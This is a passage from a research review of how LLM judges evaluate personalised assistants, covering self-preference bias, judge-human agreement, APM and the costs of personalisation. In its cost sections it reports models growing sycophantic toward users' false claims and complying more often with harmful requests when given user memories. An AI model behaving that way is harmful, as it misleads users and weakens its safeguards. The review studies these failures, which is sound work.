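Hiding the models' names stops judges from scoring by the label, but it doesn't remove their preference for familiar text. Chae and colleagues found that judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges favoured their own answers about as much without names as with them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias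 even in judges that used detailed marking criteria.

Using a judge from another model family avoids the most direct conflict, but each family has its own preferences. Although a mixed panel dilutes them, Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes relative to a panel with all four families equally represented.

Self-preference should matter little in the main OPAD results, because both answers in every pair came from the same base model. Personalized Soups has a related problem, because GPT-4 picked the winning examples in training and also judged the results, though it wasn't judging its own text. The trained policies had therefore already learned what GPT-4 counts as friendly or concise, while the baseline that only had the principle in its prompt had no such training. This gives the trained methods an advantage over plain prompting that may not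 carry over to a human reader. It should affect the comparison between Personalized Soups and Prompted-MORL less, because both learned from GPT-4's choices.

### Quality mistaken for personalisation

A judge may also rate an answer as suited to the user because it is good in general. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, tested this with answers that couldn't have been personalised, to help justify a benchmark designed to cancel such errors. They collected answers to 100 prompts from a large model (Qwen3.5-27B) and a very small one (Qwen3.5-0.8B), and gave neither any information about a user. They also ran the large model with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well and, separately, with an instruction to be warm.

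The judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer separately for quality and for personalisation. For personalisation, it had either no information about the user, a random list of traits, or a persona.

| Answers from | Quality | Personalisation, no profile | Personalisation, random traits | Personalisation, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| Small model | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
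| Large model, acting as if it knew the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Large model, told to be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |

The small model scored 16% to 30% lower than the large one on personalisation. (The paper's text gives these figures as the large model's advantage, but relative to the small model's scores, that advantage is 19% to 43%.) Neither model had any information about the user, so the gap in the judge's scores must have come from something other than personalisation, most likely general quality.

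When the judge had no profile, the large model's score rose by 369% if the model acted as if it knew the user. The judge then had nothing to check the answer against, and text that addresses the reader like an old friend sounds personal. The gain was 12.5% with random traits and 120% with a persona. The 120% figure is hard to interpret because two of the persona averages are below 1 on a stated scale of 1 to 10, so either the scale was different or the scoring went wrong.

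When the judge had no profile, pretending added 7.0 points, far more than the 0.35-point gap between the large and small models. When the judge had a profile of random traits, pretending added only 0.6 points, while the gap between the models was 1.5 points. Giving the judge a profile thus removed most of the gain from pretending, but the higher-quality model kept its advantage.

Judges in personalised win-rate tests are usually given a principle or persona, so their more serious error is probably mistaking general quality for fit to the user. The risk is greatest when the methods compared run on different base models, because the stronger model may appear better at personalisation. Zhu and colleagues and Jang and colleagues avoided this by using the same base model for every method. But a method can still improve the general quality of that model's answers, and a judge that confuses quality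 with fit would count that as better personalisation.

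## How often the judge agrees with people

Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that its verdicts match people's, but what a match shows depends on which people they use. In some studies, annotators read the same principle or profile as the judge, and the researchers count how often both pick the same answer. Both make third-person judgements, so high agreement means that the judge applies a description much as another reader would. Other studies compare the judge with the user being described, which is a harder test because users know things about themselves that no description contains.

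Reported agreement ranges from 97.5% to no better than always guessing the same answer. Part of this variation comes from whether the judge is compared with strangers or with the users themselves. The rest depends on how different the two answers are and how fully the judge's prompt describes what to look for. None of these studies used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, though two used the related models GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

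### Crowdworkers and GPT-4 on Personalized Soups

Jang and colleagues compared six methods in 15 pairings and had GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers judge them. The comparisons used 50 prompts for each of the eight simulated users when GPT-4 was the judge, and 30 when the crowdworkers were. The table shows each method's average win rate against the other five.

| Method | GPT-4 | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
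| Personalized Soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| Imitating the answers GPT-4 picked | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Preferences in the prompt | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| No preferences | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |

GPT-4 and the crowdworkers picked the same winner in 13 of the 15 pairings, and their win rates differed by about five percentage points on average. But one of the two disagreements changes which method ranks first. Personalized Soups won 53.0% of its decided comparisons with Prompted-MORL when GPT-4 judged, but only 43.8% when the crowdworkers did.

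Chance could explain the reversal, since both results are close to even. The crowdworkers preferred Prompted-MORL by 86 comparisons to 67, a win rate of 56% with a 95% interval of about 48% to 64%. GPT-4's interval also included 50%, so the two methods may be equally good.

The other reversal is between ordinary RLHF and the model that had the preferences in its prompt. The prompted model's win rate was 62% with GPT-4 as the judge and 47% in the main table of human results. The appendix instead lists a total of 98 wins to 82 for the prompted model, but its counts for the eight users add up to 114 to 66 for RLHF. The appendix totals match the main table in only five of the 15 pairings, so the human win rates are less certain than their decimal places suggest.

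These results ease the worry that GPT-4, which also picked the winning answers in training, favoured the trained methods over plain prompting. Crowdworkers gave plain prompting a lower win rate than GPT-4 did against each of the three methods trained on personal preferences, in both the main table and the appendix totals.

A judge and a crowdworker can agree on which method wins overall while often disagreeing about individual answers. Suppose each prefers method X on 55% of prompts, independently of the other. They would pick the same overall winner but agree on only 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45, or about 50%, of the individual pairs. Jang and colleagues report only the totals, which support using GPT-4 to rank methods but don't show how often it agrees with people on individual pairs.

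### Answers written to obey or break a rubric

The highest figure comes from *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reward models. Its judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, agreed with human annotators about which answer suited the user better in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs.

Each pair consists of two answers to a question from LaMP-QA, a dataset of people's questions and histories. Every question comes with a rubric of about five points that the user wants the answer to cover. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, write one answer that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it. For one user with a problem at work, the rubric includes communication with a supervisor. The answer that follows the rubric encourages a structured conversation with the supervisor, while the other focuses on narrow technical matters.

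Five annotators then scored the answers from 1 to 5. When they found an answer unsatisfactory, they wrote a critique and the researchers had the model rewrite the answer. The model rewrote at least one answer in 156 of the pairs. In the finished benchmark, the answers written to follow the rubric averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for personal fit, and those written to avoid it averaged 1.4 to 1.5.

The two answers in each pair differed so much that there was little room for disagreement. The annotators preferred the rubric-following answer in 2,827 of the 2,830 pairs, so a rule that always picked it would have agreed with them 99.9% of the time, slightly more often than the judge did. The judge contradicted them on only nine pairs, but it declared a tie on 61 pairs where they had a preference. It also gave higher scores to the answers that avoided the rubric, averaging 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared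 with the annotators' 0.12. This difference rarely changes the winner when the other answer follows the rubric closely, but it could when both answers follow it only in part.

Ma and colleagues describe the two answers as differing only in personal fit. Their annotators' scores suggest that general quality differed too, since the rubric-avoiding answers were 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on helpfulness. Without the rubric or any information about the user, Gemini 3 Flash still picked the intended answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. With the rubric and the user's history, it reached 98% to 99%. (It had written the answers itself, which may have made them easier for it to recognise.)

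The benchmark also tested general reward models without a written rubric. They were less accurate when their prompts included a user's raw history than when they included no history at all. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict the rubric from the history. Using the predicted rubric recovered the lost accuracy and often gave better results than using no history, but accuracy stayed well below what Gemini 3 Flash reached with the true rubric. The judge's main difficulty was therefore working out what the user wanted, since it could apply a written rubric almost perfectly.

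### Students and a judge on URS Bench

*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) reports 90% agreement between its judge, gpt-oss-120b, and people on answers that nobody had deliberately written to fail. The team, which is separate from the one that built AlignX, took questions from URS Bench, a collection of user queries from 2024, and gave the judge a profile of the user alongside the answers. Each profile is a short biography that a model wrote by summarising posts on Bluesky, a social network.

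To check the judge, nine computer science students made 419 judgements, each time choosing the more personalised and useful of two answers to the same question for the same profile. The students' majority choice matched the judge's on 90% of pairs, with a Cohen's κ of 0.80. The paper doesn't give the number of separate pairs. If three students judged each one, there were about 140, and the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is roughly 85% to 95%.

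The answers came from two small models, before and after training on personalised examples. That training raised the judge's average score for one model from 5.6 to 7.3 out of 10. If many pairs compared an answer from before training with one from after, the better answer was probably easy to spot. The question put to the students also combined usefulness and personal fit, so a student who chose the more useful answer would agree with a judge that mistook usefulness for personal fit. The same judge seems to have made that mistake in Spohn and colleagues' test.

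Li and colleagues also had a second judge, Qwen3-235B, score the same answers. It ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.95. The ranking is therefore less likely to depend on one judge's biases, but both judges could still favour generally better answers.

### Personalised answers against generic ones

Agreement was much lower when Zhang and colleagues asked whether personalisation had improved an answer at all. They paired prompts from a public training set with facts about real chatbot users, keeping only the facts that most annotators thought were relevant to the prompt. Five models then wrote answers using those facts. Annotators compared these with generic answers on 80 items, giving a rating for each fact from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one).

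Three annotators from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, supplied all 1,101 ratings. They were judging on behalf of users they had never met, although the facts about those users came from real people's conversations. The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. On average, they rated personalised answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only slightly better than the generic versions, and those from Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 slightly worse.

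The same five models also served as judges. The last column shows how closely each judge's ratings followed the order of the annotators' average ratings, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Judge | Average rating | Rank correlation with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
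| Qwen 3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

All five judges overrated personalisation. Llama 3.3's ratings correlated best with human ratings but were also the most inflated, so it ordered the answers well but was the worst at judging whether personalisation had helped. This inflation matters for win rates against a generic baseline, because a judge that adds nearly a point to every personalised answer will produce a high win rate even when readers are indifferent.

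The low correlations come partly from the annotators, who often disagreed with each other. Any two annotators' ratings correlated at about r = 0.325. An average of three people's ratings is steadier than one person's, so a fourth annotator of the same kind would correlate with that average at about r / √((1 + 2r)/3), or 0.44. Llama and Claude were slightly below that, and Qwen and Gemma were well below it. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on the human ratings, and these reached correlations of only about 0.3.

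Some judges erred when an answer explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, for example by opening with "Given your interest in machine learning". Zhang and colleagues compared each judge's ratings for answers with and without such a mention. The annotators' ratings differed by only 0.03 points. Several of the open models rated answers with a mention noticeably higher. GPT-5.4 was close to the annotators, rating them 0.07 points lower, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite error to the open models and rated them 0.39 points lower.

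The models that rewarded such mentions most also wrote them most often (a correlation of 0.90, though across only five models). Claude included one in just 5% of its answers. Tuning a system against a judge that rewards these mentions would probably produce an assistant that repeatedly mentions users' hobbies.

### Predicting the user's own choice

In 2024, Dong and colleagues compared judges' picks with what users themselves had chosen or written. The judge read a short profile of the user, with facts such as age, education and religion, and picked one of two options, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives results for the model the paper calls GPT-4, which its appendix identifies as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

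| Data | Option the judge had to find | With profile | Without profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | The text the user wrote | 94.6% | – |
| PRISM | The chatbot answer the user rated higher | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| OpinionQA | The user's answer to a survey question | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Empathic Conversations | The essay the user wrote about a news story | 59.1% | 49.8% |

The Reddit task was easy because one of the texts often reveals a fact in the profile. Dong and colleagues compare it to matching "I enjoy outdoor activities" with "I love hiking", and doubt that it tests personalisation at all. The essays were hard because they revealed less about the person. The news stories were chosen to upset people, and most readers reacted in similar ways.

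PRISM is the closest to a personalised win rate, because its participants rated chatbot answers in their own conversations. The judge did fairly well there, but the profile contributed little. Without one, accuracy was still 68.5%, so most of the advantage over guessing came from recognising answers that people in general like. (The appendix attributes both columns to another model, Command R+, but the figures with a profile are GPT-4o's, so the comparison may mix two models.)

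In another experiment, which used GPT-4o throughout, Dong and colleagues removed everything from the PRISM profiles except the user's religion. By the counts they report, the judge was right on 723 of 995 pairs (72.7%), the same as with all nine facts. On the survey questions, the same cut lowered accuracy from 63% to 59%. Demographic facts help somewhat in predicting opinions, but they seem to add almost nothing to predicting which chatbot answer someone preferred.

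### Keeping only the verdicts the judge is sure of

Dong and colleagues attributed much of the error to persona sparsity. They proposed having the judge rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and discarding verdicts rated below 80. GPT-4o's remaining verdicts were right 90% of the time on PRISM and 80% on OpinionQA.

The judge was highly certain about only 12% of the PRISM pairs, 16% of the survey questions and four of the 506 essay cases. At the PRISM rate, keeping only these verdicts would reduce a test of 400 comparisons to about 48, too few to tell two similar methods apart.

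The verdicts that remain may also be the wrong ones for testing personalisation. Given only the user's religion, GPT-4o was still highly certain about 92 of the PRISM pairs, compared with 120 when it had the full profile, and it was right on 88% of those 92. Religion rarely reveals which chatbot answer someone will prefer, so the judge was probably certain because one answer was plainly better. Dong and colleagues give much the same explanation. The threshold therefore tends to keep PRISM pairs where the profile isn't needed, which are the least useful for comparing two ways of personalising.

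The judge's certainty ratings worked more as intended on OpinionQA, where they depended on the information in the person's profile. Cutting the profile to religion alone reduced the number of highly certain verdicts from 480 to 10.

The threshold also doesn't carry over between judges. GPT-3.5's certainty was high on 97% of the survey questions, and it was right on 57% of those. Command R+'s certainty was high on two of more than 3,000 questions. An experimenter would therefore have to test a new judge's certainty against real users' answers before relying on it. Allowing ties could not replace the threshold, because the judges rarely declared one.

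### Strangers make similar mistakes

A human annotator given the same profile does no better than the judge. Dong and colleagues asked crowdworkers in the United States to predict the answers to 300 of the survey questions, with three people per question. Individual crowdworkers were right 60% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 190 questions (63%), and GPT-4o was right on 187 (62%).

GPT-4o got 38 of its 48 high-certainty questions right, and the crowdworkers got 30 of their 42. Dong and colleagues conclude that the judge surpasses people in such cases. The samples are too small to establish this, and the two sets of questions might not have been equally hard.

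If strangers are right only 63% of the time, a judge's agreement with them is weak evidence about users. Suppose a judge agrees with such annotators on 90% of questions. On the other 10%, only one of them is right. The judge's accuracy could then be anywhere from 53%, if the annotators are right on all of those questions, to 73%, if the judge is right on all of them.

The studies with strangers are still useful for written principles, because a stranger can read the same instruction as the user and look for the same features in the text.

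### Researchers rating their own reports

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) tested MyScholarQA both with judges and with its users. The system answers research questions with long reports on the scientific literature. It infers a profile from papers the user selects, proposes "actions" to adapt the report, such as adding a section on metrics, and writes the report following the actions the user approves.

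In tests with synthetic users, a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge read the user's profile and preferred personalised actions to generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote the actions. One researcher judged a sample of these comparisons without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with it on 93% of them. The researchers checked other yes-or-no measures the same way and revised the judging prompts wherever agreement was low. After these revisions, agreement on those measures ranged from 82% to 97%.

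Five real users in an early trial showed no such preference, liking about 60% of both the personalised and the generic actions. The trial was small and used an earlier version of the system, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the judge's. Still, a win rate above 90% is hard to reconcile with users liking both kinds about equally. The judge's choices may reflect which actions drew on the profile rather than which ones users wanted.

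Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while they used the tool with their own papers and questions. The participants were satisfied with 73% of what they rated. From their complaints, the researchers identified nine common flaws that none of the earlier automatic measures had caught:

- Profiles used terms from the wrong field, applied a statement about one paper to all of a user's work, presented a convention of the whole field as a personal trait, or described the user through a false contrast.
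- Proposed actions were too narrow or strayed from the question.
- Reports were too vague, had the wrong format, or ignored part of an approved action.

The researchers next tested whether judges could find these flaws when told what to look for. For each output that a user disliked, they added two that the same user liked, one chosen at random and one similar in style. Four judges received the material the user had seen, a definition of the flaw and six examples, and predicted whether the user would be satisfied. Always answering "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time, and no judge did significantly better. Giving fewer examples didn't help, and neither did dropping the definition and asking only whether the user would be satisfied.

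Some judges may have had a modest ability that this test was too small to detect. For a flaw with 20 complaints, a judge makes 60 predictions and would need to get about 47 right, or 78%, to beat the constant guess convincingly. Correcting for testing several judges on nine flaws would raise that threshold. But a judge that can't clearly beat a constant guess is of little use in an evaluation.

A judge could not have detected some complaints from the text. Users rejected statements in their profiles that were accurate but unimportant to them, and declined actions because they didn't trust the tool to carry them out.

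Few researchers check for this kind of failure. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. Seventeen or eighteen used LLM judges (the paper gives both numbers), and ten of those tested the judge's reliability. Only two of the 31 studied real users who supplied their own inputs and rated the results. One was the earlier study by Balepur's group in which students wrote personas and rated the answers. The review covered only papers with "personalized" or "personalization" in the title, so it may have missed relevant work.

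### Giving the judge a person's past decisions

If profiles reveal too little, a judge might learn more from a person's past judgements. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and could also choose "neutral". Each made 100 judgements for each task they worked on, 4,200 in all. The annotators gave their own verdicts, but on other people's conversations.

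The software also recorded what the annotators inspected, in what order and for how long, and the annotators later watched replays of their sessions and explained their reasoning aloud. The judge received one to eight of a person's past decisions, with or without the explanations and inspection records, and predicted that person's verdicts on new pairs. It first predicted whether the person would have a preference and, if so, which answer they would choose.

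The best version was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than the same kind of judge without examples. The explanations helped most. The recordings were cheaper to collect but often made the predictions worse, perhaps because the order in which someone reads two answers is a poor predictor of which one they will like.

The 9.9-point gain is the largest among many combinations of model, number of examples and type of information, so a typical gain is smaller. He and colleagues also drew each set of examples only once, and another draw might have helped more or less. The judge without examples also saw no demonstration of the task, so this comparison can't separate what the judge learned about one person from what it learned about the task. Examples from a different annotator would make a better control.

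Some people's verdicts were consistently harder to predict than others'. The difficulty depended on how far someone's verdicts departed from the consensus and, especially for helpfulness, on how they used the neutral option. This is a problem for personalisation because people with unusual tastes have the most to gain from it, but a judge is most likely to get their verdicts wrong.

Past decisions also take more effort to collect than a profile, because someone has to make them. The most useful kind came with a spoken explanation, which few chatbot users would take the time to give.

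### Questions a judge answers well

A judge is most reliable when the prompt states what to look for and a reader could find it in the text. The question "Does this answer cover communication with a supervisor?" meets both conditions, and Zhu and colleagues' question about which answer sounds more like a poet's mostly does too. A large lead on such a question would probably remain if human readers replaced the judge. A small lead is less likely to remain, as the comparison between Personalized Soups and Prompted-MORL shows. When both answers follow a principle reasonably well, readers cannot tell from the instruction which is better and have to rely on their own taste.

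Predicting which answer a particular user would prefer is a different task from judging which answer people in general prefer, even though the judge returns A or B in both cases. Given only a persona, the judge has to guess, and on PRISM it mostly chose what people in general like. Experimenters can make the task easier by having users write down what they want from an answer, so that the judge can check the answers against that list. However, only the users can say whether the list includes what mattered to them.

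## Costs of personalisation that a win rate leaves out

A win rate on a principle doesn't measure what a method's answers gave up to follow it. For a user who wanted simple, informative and sassy answers, one of Jang and colleagues' merged models explained that the ancient Greeks and Romans used bananas to carry love letters. A judge asked only which answer is sassier could count this as a win. (The small base model might have made up something similar without any preferences, so the example doesn't show that personalisation caused the error.)

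### General helpfulness

To check whether personalisation made answers worse overall, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their six methods again, asking only which answer was generally better. Ordinary RLHF came first, although it had the lowest average win rate when GPT-4 judged the methods on the users' preferences. The three methods trained on personal preferences did about as well as the base model given no preferences. The model given the preferences only in its prompt did clearly worse than the rest.

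The comparison favours RLHF, because GPT-4 also supplied the general preferences that RLHF learned from. It also penalises the personalised methods for doing what the simulated users asked. Six of the eight users wanted answers that were unfriendly, that only a doctoral student could understand, or both, and few people would call such answers generally better. Following user preferences is a weaker explanation for the helpfulness that plain prompting lost. The trained methods lost less, even though they had higher average win rates on those preferences with both GPT-4 and the crowdworkers as judges.

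A user may knowingly accept a less helpful answer in exchange for a preferred style. Someone who asks for short answers knows that those answers will leave things out. Jang and colleagues work with preferences that users explicitly declare, partly to give users this kind of control. On this view, a drop in general helpfulness may only mean that the user's taste differs from the average, which is the reason for personalising.

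This defence works best when users know what they want and can see what they are giving up. A user who asks for a sassy answer can tell whether it is sassy, but may not know that the story about the love letters is false. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) suggests that designers focus more on alignment where people know their preferences well. It also argues that users can sometimes gain by choosing less personalisation, even without counting any privacy benefit.

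### Safety and reasoning

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) call the loss of a model's general abilities the "personalization tax". To measure it, they fine-tuned separate copies of a reward model, which already recognised safe and well-reasoned answers, on individual users' preferences. They then tested the copies on RewardBench, which measures how well reward models judge chat, reasoning and safety.

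After personalisation, scores for safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% on two of three datasets. These were the Personalized Soups preferences and PersonalLLM, which uses reward models to simulate users. The scores barely changed on the third, TL;DR, where human annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts. Since TL;DR also involved fine-tuning, fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to explain the losses on the other two.

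At least one user differed from the others on 49% of the TL;DR pairs, 87% of the PersonalLLM pairs and all of the Personalized Soups pairs. Where users disagreed little, personalisation also did little to improve predictions of their choices. The benefit and the cost therefore appeared together, though three datasets can't establish a rule. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) notes that some studies find personalised methods ahead, while others find that non-personalised ones often match or beat them.

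These tests scored reward models, not an assistant's answers. A language model trained on a damaged reward model could learn to write less safe answers, but the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model would limit the change. OPAD uses no separately trained reward model, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. Assistants that only read stored facts about a user have a different safety problem. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, found that assistants complied with harmful requests 16% to 244% more often when given harmless memories of a user's everyday life, depending on the model and the memory system.

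### Users with rare tastes

An average can rise while some users do worse. Suppose that 90 of 100 users have common tastes and ten have rare ones, and that an experimenter compares two methods with the same generic answers:

| | Win rate, 90 users with common tastes | Win rate, 10 users with rare tastes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60% | 60% | 60.0% |
| Method B | 66% | 30% | 62.4% |

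Method B has the higher average, but it halves the win rate for the ten users with rare tastes, who would be better off with the generic answers. If the test has 400 comparisons spread evenly over the users, 40 come from this group. That is enough to notice such a large drop, provided the experimenter reports the group separately. A group that makes up 1% of users would have only four comparisons.

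Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern among the eight simulated users of PersonalLLM. They trained reward models in several ways and measured how often each model predicted each user's choices. User 8 agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs, so a system that always followed the majority would pick the answer this user liked less on the other 67%.

Separate reward models for each user preserved User 8's preferences, but a single model trained on everyone's choices did not. A third method, which learns from all users together while keeping a numerical representation of each, preserved them only partly. This method had the best average accuracy, up to 6% higher than the separate models, so choosing a method by its average would have served User 8 less well than using separate models.

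User 8 is a reward model, so this result doesn't show how many people have such unusual tastes. The five human annotators in the TL;DR data each agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of pairs, so none of them was a minority user in this sense. But five people are too few to show that such users are uncommon. The Personalized Soups win rates don't show how common they are either, because the eight combinations of preferences are weighted equally, as if all were equally common.

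Separate models also need a lot of data from each user. Dong and colleagues tested methods for new users with only 30 to 300 recorded choices. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user worked only slightly better than using the pooled model, and people with rare tastes are probably the least likely to have a close match. A method trained to learn from a few examples did much better. But in their summary of the methods, Dong and colleagues don't credit any with both adapting to new users and protecting minorities.

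### Preferences that don't belong in the answer

Over-personalisation means using information about a user where it doesn't help. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose cat has been moody and who wants to buy it Valentine's Day gifts. The assistant has stored that the user likes a lively home and often organises small reunions, so its suggestions drift towards a party, which is unlikely to suit the cat.

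Feng and colleagues compared the model's token probabilities with and without the stored preference. Words such as "reunion" and "lively" were extremely unlikely without it and much more likely with it. OPAD amplifies this change in probability, so it would make the intrusion worse if its principle were irrelevant to the question. A judge given the preference and asked to pick the answer that fitted it better could also count the party suggestions as a win.

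To measure the problem, Feng and colleagues built a test of 953 requests, each paired with a preference. Depending on the case, the correct response is to ignore the preference, use it alongside general advice, or let it govern the answer. For example, when recommending books, an assistant should ignore that the user likes blue. It can offer some spicy options to someone who likes spicy food, but it should never recommend steak to a vegetarian.

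The first task was to choose the correct way to treat a preference. When a preference was irrelevant, people ignored it 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small model Qwen2.5-7B 6%, although the prompt told the models to consider whether the preference applied.

In a second task, the models wrote answers and GPT-4.1 judged them. Its judgments agreed closely with those of two human annotators who followed the same guidelines (a weighted κ of 0.87). With the same kind of reminder in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B handled irrelevant preferences correctly in 38% of cases, while the three larger models did so in only 2% to 8%. Feng and colleagues argue that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. These results fit that claim better than those of the first task, where the smallest model came last. But Qwen2.5-7B also failed to follow about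 a third of the relevant preferences, so some of its success with irrelevant ones was probably due to the same failure.

The test can't show how often real assistants make this mistake, because its designers deliberately supplied irrelevant preferences, but it does show that the mistake is partly avoidable. Feng and colleagues had models consider how plausible it was that this user wanted a preference applied, and whether someone who wanted that would have phrased the request that way. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 ignored irrelevant preferences in 70% of its written answers and still followed every relevant one. The procedure takes about twice as much computation as ordinary step-by-step prompting.

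*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested complete memory systems, which also choose what to retrieve. It asked six models 1,700 questions based on the conversation histories of 20 users, and scored the answers for irrelevant personal references, repetition and sycophancy. Adding memory lowered a model's overall score by 26% to 61%. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since a model without memory has no personal facts to bring up. But memory also made models accept more false claims related to the user's interests. GPT-4o mini's score for resisting such claims fell from 81 out of 100 to between 38 and 44, depending on the memory system.

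Users could come to believe errors of this kind. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had small models play students and larger models play teachers. The students asked about 100 facts that they couldn't supply on their own, and in half of the experiment the teacher had access to the user's history. Students of these personalised teachers were 10.5% less accurate on average. Real students might notice some of the errors or check the answers elsewhere, so the figure is a poor estimate of the effect on people.

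### Emotional support and independent judgement

Personalisation can also change how readily a model disagrees with the user. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl had nine models answer the same questions with and without a persona in the prompt. The questions came from requests for personal advice, moral disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the person asking, and debates. GPT-4o mini then compared the two answers on one quality at a time. The table shows how often it picked the personalised answer, where 50% means no difference.

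| Quality | Personal advice | Moral disputes | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| More emotionally validating | 66% | 64% | – |
| Softer and less directive | 70% | 68% | – |
| More accepting of the user's framing | 27% | 51% | – |
| Places more responsibility on the user | – | 50% | – |
| More open and less confident | – | – | 70% |

Personalised answers offered more emotional support in both settings where the judge measured it. They were also more likely to challenge the assumptions behind the question in personal advice, but more open to the user's side in debates. Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalisation makes a model more independent as an adviser and less so as a debating partner.

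The contrast between the roles depends partly on the measures. Kelley and Riedl treated words such as "might" and "perhaps" as evidence of openness, and so of lost independence, in the debates, but as a softer tone in personal advice. Personalisation increased the use of these words by about the same amount in both roles. The clearest sign of independence in advice was that the model challenged the user's framing, which they didn't measure in the debates.

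They also ran ten-round debates, with one model playing both sides. Telling the defending model its opponent's persona didn't significantly increase how often it abandoned its position. The defender gave way more often when the opponent also argued from personal experience. But this changed the arguments too, so the defender may have yielded because they were more persuasive, not because it knew more about its opponent.

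Models were less accurate on law and philosophy questions with known answers when the user insisted on a wrong answer, but adding a persona made little further difference. This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' results. The results probably differ because the false claims in their study concerned the user's own interests, while a random persona has little to do with a question about criminal procedure.

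The findings on tone and framing all depend on GPT-4o mini's judgements, and Kelley and Riedl report no check of these against human judgements. They randomised the order of the answers, so position bias can't systematically favour the personalised ones, but it can still pull the results towards 50%. The study may therefore underestimate the increases in emotional support, and its results near 50% for moral disputes are weak evidence that personalisation had no effect there.

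The judge could also err in the other direction by counting a mention of the user's traits as emotional support, much as some judges in Zhang and colleagues' study overrated answers that mentioned facts about the user. This error is less likely to affect the results on softer language, because a reader can check the wording directly. Users might not separate tone from content as clearly as the study does. Kelley and Riedl acknowledge that people may take a warm, hedged answer as agreement even when a careful reading shows that it disagrees.

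## Evaluation designs that correct for the judge's errors

Experimenters can't remove every bias from a judge, but they can sometimes design a test so that the biases cancel out. They can also measure the judge's errors against people's verdicts and use them to correct the win rate. Both approaches rely on assumptions, some of which can easily fail in tests of personalisation.

### A benchmark with random tastes

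Spohn and colleagues built the Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM) benchmark to make a judge's biases cancel. Its simulated users have traits that show in their writing, such as enthusiasm, anxiety or verbosity, and preferences for certain kinds of answers, such as persuasive, casual or gentle ones. The benchmark links traits to preferences at random, so enthusiastic users may want persuasive answers in one run and answers that are not at all gentle in the next.

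The benchmark has ten user traits and ten response principles. A list of numbers, a, describes each user, with +1 for a trait the user shows, −1 for its opposite and 0 for an inactive trait. A hidden matrix, C, has a row for each principle and a column for each trait. Multiplying C by a gives the user's preferences, p = Ca. In the main experiments, each user has one active trait, and C links each trait to a single principle with a random plus or minus sign.

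The judge, gpt-oss-120b, rates from 1 to 10 how strongly an answer y shows each principle j. If J_j(y) is that rating, the answer's score for the user is

score = p₁J₁(y) + p₂J₂(y) + … + p₁₀J₁₀(y)

The same model writes each user's history by rewording ordinary prompts in the user's manner, so an anxious user's requests contain phrases such as "nervous about". The history shows the user's trait but not their preference, so a method has to learn how the two are linked from 4,000 training users, who will score any answer it tries, and then apply that to 1,000 new users. Spohn and colleagues repeat the test with ten random matrices and average the results.

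### Why ignoring the user earns nothing

Spohn and colleagues prove that a model that ignores the user has an expected score of zero, however biased the judge is. The proof needs each entry of C to average zero over the random draws, and the draw to be independent of the user's traits, the prompt and the answer. It then takes three steps:

1. Because p = Ca, the score is a sum of terms of the form C_ji × a_i × J_j(y), with one term for each principle j and trait i.
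2. C_ji is independent of the rest of its term, so the term's average is the average of C_ji times the average of a_i × J_j(y).
3. The average of C_ji is zero, so every term averages zero, and so does the sum.

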